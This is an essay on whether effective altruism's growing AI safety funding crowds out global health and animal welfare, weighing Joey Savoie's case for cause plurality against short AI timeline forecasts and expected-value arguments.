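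Crowding out is harder to rule out in animal welfare than in global health. Coefficient Giving said it was "significantly growing" its farm animal giving in 2026 but gave no figure. The EA Animal Welfare Fund, which pools smaller donations, raised over $10 million in 2025 and was aiming for $20 million in 2026. Even that target is only about 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety.

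### What would other causes have received without AI?

Some crowding out within Coefficient Giving is almost certain. In the same letter, Berger acknowledged "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", although nearly every fund had a higher budget in 2026. The organisation tries to spend so that an extra dollar does about as much good in any fund. If it decides that an extra dollar does more good in AI safety than in malaria, it should shift money towards AI safety, and with a fixed total budget, malaria work would get less.

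But the budget isn't fixed, and AI is one of the reasons. Reid said the malaria commitments were made partly because Tuna and Moskovitz want to give faster, and partly because other donors are expected to bring much more money soon. If that happens, the cheapest ways to save lives will be harder to find later, so it makes sense to spend more now and help charities expand. Much of this money would come from AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

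A smaller amount of funding is set to go directly from AI investments to malaria prevention. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and it will now donate any equity it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). This is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work independent of the companies it funds. The donation won't produce cash for some time.

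This is strong evidence against the idea that growth in AI must take money from other causes. It is weaker evidence that EA's focus on AI risk helped those causes, because AI founders would be rich whether or not EA worried about AI. The focus may have helped if it made some founders more likely to give to the charities EA recommends, but the grant figures can't show whether it did.

The money may not last either. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, calls Coefficient Giving's increase in global health spending "a temporary surge". Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and other major funders have much of their wealth invested in AI. One commenter on Chen's questions would have given at least a 10% chance that leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. If that happened, malaria charities that had expanded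 using AI wealth might have to shrink along with the AI safety groups.

### Has AI safety taken people?

About 400 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2022. By September 2025 about 1,100 did, with 600 doing technical research and 500 doing other work such as policy and advocacy. These estimates count staff at a list of organisations, so they miss many academics and include some people who mostly work on something else. A researcher at a centre listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to AI safety.

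The headcounts don't show where those people came from. Many of the technical researchers probably never considered working on malaria or farm animals, and junior candidates are plentiful. Technical fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The field is short of people for other jobs, such as leading research, heading operations and running training programmes. Employers can hire accountants and lawyers from anywhere, but they often have to recruit inside the community for roles that require knowledge of the field. EA community builders are among the obvious candidates. Health and animal charities also want experienced managers who share their values, so AI safety is most likely to take people from other causes when it fills these roles.

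Someone who becomes convinced that AI is the most urgent problem is right to move into AI work, and EA exists partly to make such moves possible. Berger spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health and related causes, and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. He took it more seriously as AI kept improving faster than he expected. Savoie values a movement that can pivot to a better cause, so he could hardly object to a change of mind like this. His criticism has more force when people move because the jobs, grants and advice all favor AI.

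Forum users argued about this in March 2026, after Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, called for a revival of in-person EA communities. One commenter replied that people outside AI had less and less reason to take part, because funding for their projects had "dried up" and at EA Global they mostly met people who could rarely help them or who looked down on their work. The commenter gave the example of Forethought, which used to pay for dozens of doctoral students from many fields to spend a month in Oxford researching global priorities. Now its own staff study the transition to superintelligent AI.

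Another user replied that Founders Pledge had moved $25 million in 2022 and $140 million in 2024, and that only 10 of the 148 jobs Probably Good had listed in four days were explicitly in AI safety. The first commenter conceded the point about large organisations but not about individuals, who in their experience had far fewer fellowships and grants to apply for than five years earlier. The other user disputed that too, and listed several current programmes. Neither had a count of such opportunities over time, which they would have needed to settle the disagreement.

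Reardon largely agreed with the commenter about who controls the institutions. He thought the people running CEA and 80,000 Hours, the talent infrastructure funded by Coefficient Giving, had mostly lost interest in views about causes that don't assume transformative AI is coming. He said they still invited people from other causes to conferences and supported groups that discussed those causes, but did little of this compared with their support for AI. He agreed that this imbalance did "stack the deck against non-AI causes" for people choosing careers. 80,000 Hours' change of focus in 2025 fits that description.

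Coefficient Giving pays for some recruitment outside AI. Its Effective Giving & Careers fund supports career advice, new charities and fundraising for global health. Coefficient Giving says the fund has made more than 60 grants worth over $30 million since 2022. In 2026, Coefficient Giving nearly tripled the money available to the fund.

The first commenter added that many of the people who felt left out did not dispute that AI was the most important issue. They had spent years building careers in other fields, often on EA's own earlier advice, and did not plan to start again. Someone in global health with time for perhaps two conferences a year might learn more at a global health conference. Reardon thought that had always been true for specialists, but asked them to come to EA Global anyway and teach newcomers about their work.

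## Why does Savoie want the movement to keep several causes?

Savoie accepts longtermism's moral premise that people in the far future matter. When Greenberg asked him in the Clearer Thinking interview where he disagreed with the argument, he said that most of his concerns were about evidence. He thought people relied too heavily on one method, usually a simple expected value calculation. He wanted to know which outcomes a project depended on, how sure anyone could be of affecting them, and how well earlier attempts to shape the future had worked. He also said that many of the longtermists' assumptions "don't hold", but he didn't say which ones.

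### A threshold for evidence

Savoie treats expected value as "one tool of many". He considers a high estimate a reason to take a project seriously, but he prefers projects that look good on several tools to those that look astronomically good on one and mediocre on the rest. His three examples of tools are an expected value calculation, the judgement of experts, and a scorecard that adds up weighted factors instead of multiplying them. Adding limits how much each factor can contribute, so one enormous number can't outweigh all the others. He looks for options that hold up on at least 80% of his tools, which means all of them if he uses only three.

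He also has an "evidentiary threshold", which an argument must pass before it counts for anything, however large the payoff.

A hypothetical donor with $10 million could save 2,000 lives by buying bednets, if bednets save one life for every $5,000. The donor could instead fund a project that might prevent human extinction, and so save the thirteen trillion people who may yet be born.

| Chance that the project prevents extinction | Expected lives saved | Compared with bednets |
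|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 13 million | 6,500 times as many |
| 1 in a billion | 13,000 | 6.5 times as many |
| 1 in 100 billion | 130 | about a fifteenth as many |

The project has the higher expected value if its chance of success is better than about one in 6.5 billion. Nobody can tell one in a billion from one in 100 billion by looking at the evidence, so the result depends on which number someone picks. Greenberg had a similar worry. He said the mathematical case for maximising expected value is strong for small bets with real probabilities and a single kind of good, and much weaker when somebody has made up the probability.

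Under Savoie's threshold, the project gets no weight until there is better evidence. This keeps huge numbers from swaying him, but he didn't say how much evidence is enough, and a strict threshold would rule out preparing for anything that has never happened. He evidently doesn't apply it that strictly, since his own charity incubator was looking at pandemic preparedness at the time.

He put it more mildly two years later in a question-and-answer thread, *AMA with Ambitious Impact’s Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (2025). A reader asked whether he would commit to a cause that expected value strongly favoured if his other tools disagreed. Savoie replied that he would not trade away "true" expected value, but that in practice people only have models of it. He discounts uncertain models because estimated effects usually move closer to zero as more evidence comes in.

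This version is easier to defend, because discounting a shaky estimate is part of estimating expected value well. But a large enough payoff can still outweigh a fixed discount. Cutting the one-in-a-billion estimate by 99% leaves 130 expected lives, fewer than bednets would save. If someone thinks the future will hold a thousand times as many people, the same discount leaves 130,000, and the project again looks better than bednets. To prevent this, the discount would have to grow with the size of the claim, and Savoie didn't say whether his does.

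### Feedback, deference and dependence on a few funders

Savoie gave the interview five months after FTX collapsed, and he used the collapse as an example several times. He thought such disasters were less likely in work on animals and poverty, where good feedback lets people catch mistakes early, before they build up and cause a crash. For example, a malaria charity can count nets and cases, but a group trying to lower the risk of extinction may never learn whether it succeeded.

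FTX's failure illustrates the danger of relying on a few rich donors. It is weak evidence about research on the long-term future, because FTX was a company with customers, investors and daily prices. Savoie hoped the movement would respond with better governance, fewer assumptions about future money and more diverse views. He did not want people to become afraid of starting things, since a failed charity uses up perhaps two years of two founders' time and half a million dollars.

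Savoie's general advice to people in EA was to "defer less". He thought many talented newcomers follow a thought leader when they would have been leaders themselves had they joined ten years earlier. He admitted that he benefits from this, because some of them follow him. He also believed near-term causes had more support than it seemed, because people working on them rarely write on the Forum or go on podcasts. If he is right, a newcomer who defers to the public debate will overestimate how many members favour longtermism.

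Someone who has never studied AI should defer somewhat to people who have. But if a thousand people adopt one person's view, their agreement adds no evidence for it, which was Plant's point about reading more copies of the same newspaper.

Savoie also wants more people to control the money. He told Greenberg he wanted 25 foundations making their own decisions rather than 25 that all give to one person who decides for them. One way to do this is a funding circle, in which donors share information but choose grants separately. Donors in a circle can still make the same mistake if they all read the same research. Savoie's forum page lists several circles, covering mental health, global health, animals and charities that support other charities, but none for AI safety. In early 2026 he published a book for donors, announced in *I wrote a book about philanthropy*. It teaches methods because he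 prefers that to telling people which cause to support.

### Which causes can anyone compare?

Savoie turned these worries into a proposal in *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization* (2024). He thinks most of the charity world prioritizes too little and EA often prioritizes too much. He would like the movement to have something like a top five list of causes and another of careers. He admits that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary, but thinks a short list is better than a single favourite or no priorities. His examples are about health, income and animals, so applying the post to AI is an inference.

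Savoie mainly argues that the movement should be modest about comparisons that are hard to make. Some are easier than others, just as it is easy from far away to tell a mountain from a hill but hard to tell which of two mountains is taller. Two malaria charities that both try to prevent child deaths are easy to compare. Health charities that treat different diseases are harder, but researchers can use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. Comparing health with income is harder still, and GiveWell uses surveys of donors, recipients and staff to do it. Savoie thinks an evaluator that gave income four times as much weight could recommend quite different charities and still be convincing. He considers it close to impossible to compare shrimp welfare with bednets, because the answer depends on whether shrimp are sentient and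 on how to compare very different kinds of evidence.

Savoie would drop donkey sanctuaries, which get a surprising amount of money, but would not choose between shrimp and bednets. Comparing AI safety with bednets is presumably among the hardest cases. James Snowden, a commenter who had evaluated both mental health and life-saving programmes, made roughly this point. He felt "swamped by uncertainty" when comparing farm animal welfare, global health and global catastrophic risks, which include AI, and thought EA could be more pluralistic across those areas.

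Snowden agreed with almost all of the post but worried about people stringing together "plausible" assumptions without defending them as their best guess. If an argument needs four independent assumptions and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. Snowden wanted somebody to argue that income deserves four times the weight, not just that it might. Longtermists would also find this test hard to meet, because their argument has several steps that are each easier to call plausible than to show to be true.

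Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, thought the hard comparisons had clear answers. Grilo estimated that campaigns for cage-free hens were 462 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and that the Shrimp Welfare Project was 64,300 times as cost-effective. These figures relied on Rethink Priorities' models of how much animals can feel. Even with the least favourable model, the hen campaigns were 2.44 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Nick Laing, who liked Savoie's post, objected that the models mostly share the same assumptions, so enormous uncertainty remains even when they agree. Grilo replied that two models that don't rely on animals' behaviour give chickens an even greater capacity for welfare than the estimate used to calculate the 462 figure.

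The shrimp figures are far less stable. In a comment on Savoie's *Everything is neglected* (2026), one reader calculated that a programme to stun shrimp before slaughter could be anywhere from 0.00167 to 1,670 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. This millionfold range comes from a single assumption about how welfare scales with the number of neurons. It supports Savoie's modesty about shrimp, though not necessarily about hens.

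### The tenth animal charity

Savoie argues that even if one cause is better on average, the next charity started in it may not be better than one started in another cause. A new charity needs founders, an idea and funding, and each cause has a limited supply of all three. He told Greenberg that good people run out faster than good ideas. If AIM launched ten animal charities a year, he thinks the weakest two would be nowhere near as good as the best two, and only a small minority of the ten would find long-term funding. He suspects that more than three to five new charities a year in any one area would compete for the same staff, donors and mentors.

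Suppose the best new animal charity would do 10 units of good, the next 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. The best new health charity would do 6, the next 5, and the third 4. Starting all ten animal charities would do 55 units of good in total, while starting the best seven and the three health charities would do 64.

Even someone who only wants to do the most good can accept this argument for spreading out, but it depends on the causes being fairly close in effectiveness. Savoie concedes that if one cause were thousands of times better than the rest, its tenth-best charity could beat the best charity in any other cause. He calls claims of such large differences bold and unsupported. Many longtermists make them, so the disagreement depends again on whether the large numbers deserve any weight.

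Savoie said he would want some diversity even without diminishing returns. He likes the idea of a moral parliament, in which a person gives each ethical view seats according to how plausible it seems. The majority can often grant a minority view's top priority while giving up little.

### People, new causes and shared lessons

Savoie also argues that people differ in what suits and motivates them, so a movement with several causes can make good use of more people. The commenter tlevin replied that people underrate specialisation, since someone with two half-time jobs in different causes will probably achieve less than someone with one full-time job, and people judge donations best in the field they work in. But tlevin accepted that movements and large funders benefit from variety, and Savoie had told Greenberg that he wants each charity to commit fully to its own cause. The two mostly agree,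 because a movement can cover several causes even if each member works on only one.

It is less clear that breadth brings in more money. David Nash pointed out in the thread that organisations devoted to one cause seem to raise much more than those that cover many. But Savoie said in the 2025 thread that his conversations with wealthy donors at philanthropy conferences tend to go better than a typical charity's because he can discuss 50 charities instead of one. Both could be right, since a donor who has already chosen a cause has little use for charities that work on others.

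Another reason is Cause X, a cause not yet identified that may be better than all those the movement now supports. Savoie points out that EA arrived at its present causes partly through history and circumstance. Nobody has gone through every problem that causes more than ten million DALYs and checked whether it deserves more attention. He thinks a movement that has spent years on one cause will rarely abandon it, while one with several can more easily add another. That seems right, but having a top five would not be enough to find Cause X. Somebody has to fund the search, and supporters of the five causes would have reasons to defend their places on the list.

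Savoie's last argument is that people working on different causes learn from each other. AIM's animal charities have benefited a lot from working alongside its global health charities. This is a modest advantage, because a movement with one cause could still hire people from other fields or copy their methods.

Because returns diminish quickly, Savoie doubts that people do more good in practice by backing only their best guess when they are just 51% sure of it. He also thinks that few people have studied the question enough to favour their own ethics over everyone else's, and that people's values may change, as they probably have before. He asks how a donor would want others to give if the donor could have been any of them, with any of their beliefs.

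This works well when the options are close in value. But being 51% sure that AI safety is better than malaria work doesn't tell us how much better it might be. If AI safety would do a hundred times as much good where it is the better cause, and malaria work only twice as much where it is, AI safety should get most of the next dollars until its returns fall. To resist that conclusion, Savoie has to appeal to diminishing returns or to his doubts about the hundredfold figure.

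### If very capable AI is a few years away

Savoie's threshold is aimed at tiny probabilities and distant payoffs, but recent forecasts suggest that AI risk involves neither. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a good deal. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on it than on the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

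Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). But Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%, and the two agreed that the difference was not huge.

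Some researchers also think the danger is large. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. He gives a one in three chance that, on the current path, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Mowshowitz paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can (*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

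If Erdil's 20% figure is right and such AI would have only a one in twenty chance of killing everyone, the overall risk is 1%. For the roughly eight billion people already alive, that means 80 million expected deaths.

The evidence has also improved since 2023, although some of it is still judgement. Lifland and colleagues rely heavily on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study, looked at internal data and interviewed staff. It found that model scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and stressed how uncertain this was. METR's public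 report leaves out the detailed evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the explanation.

Even so, measured trends now support concern about AI, as do the opinions of researchers who disagree about dates. Savoie looks for agreement between several tools, and by that test the danger from AI deserves to be taken seriously. His threshold is still a good objection to projects justified only by an enormous future population.

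How much a particular grant helps is still uncertain. If $1 billion of safety work cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9%, each $10 million saves 80,000 lives in expectation, 40 times as many as bednets did in the earlier example. If it cuts the risk only to 0.999%, each $10 million saves 800, fewer than half as many as bednets. So Savoie's question about whether anyone can affect the outcome still matters. Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. That is worrying, but even a much smaller chance of success could justify a great deal of spending.

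Diminishing returns matter too, and more so now that Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in a year. In *Everything is neglected*, which doesn't mention AI, Savoie argues that donors should judge how neglected a cause is against the alternatives they are considering. By that test, AI safety looks less neglected than farm animal welfare. One commenter preferred to compare what a problem has received with what it needs, and noted that climate change has received far more than AI safety but may be no closer to having enough. Savoie rejects this comparison because almost every cause is short of what it needs.

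His argument from personal fit hardly depends on when advanced AI arrives. A good manager of vaccination programmes may have little to offer AI safety, and many of the children those programmes protect would benefit before 2029. Short timelines do more to weaken the case for seeking Cause X, because a ten-year search is worth less if the world may change completely in two years. But fast AI progress could also create new causes, such as those MacAskill wants the movement to take up.

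Short timelines make Savoie's warnings about deference and concentrated funding more important. If most of the movement relies on the same few forecasters and funders, one mistake about AI will affect almost everything the movement does, and there may be little time to correct it. A movement that gave up its other causes in 2026 would have neglected them for fourteen years if Erdil's forecast is right and full automation does not come until 2040.
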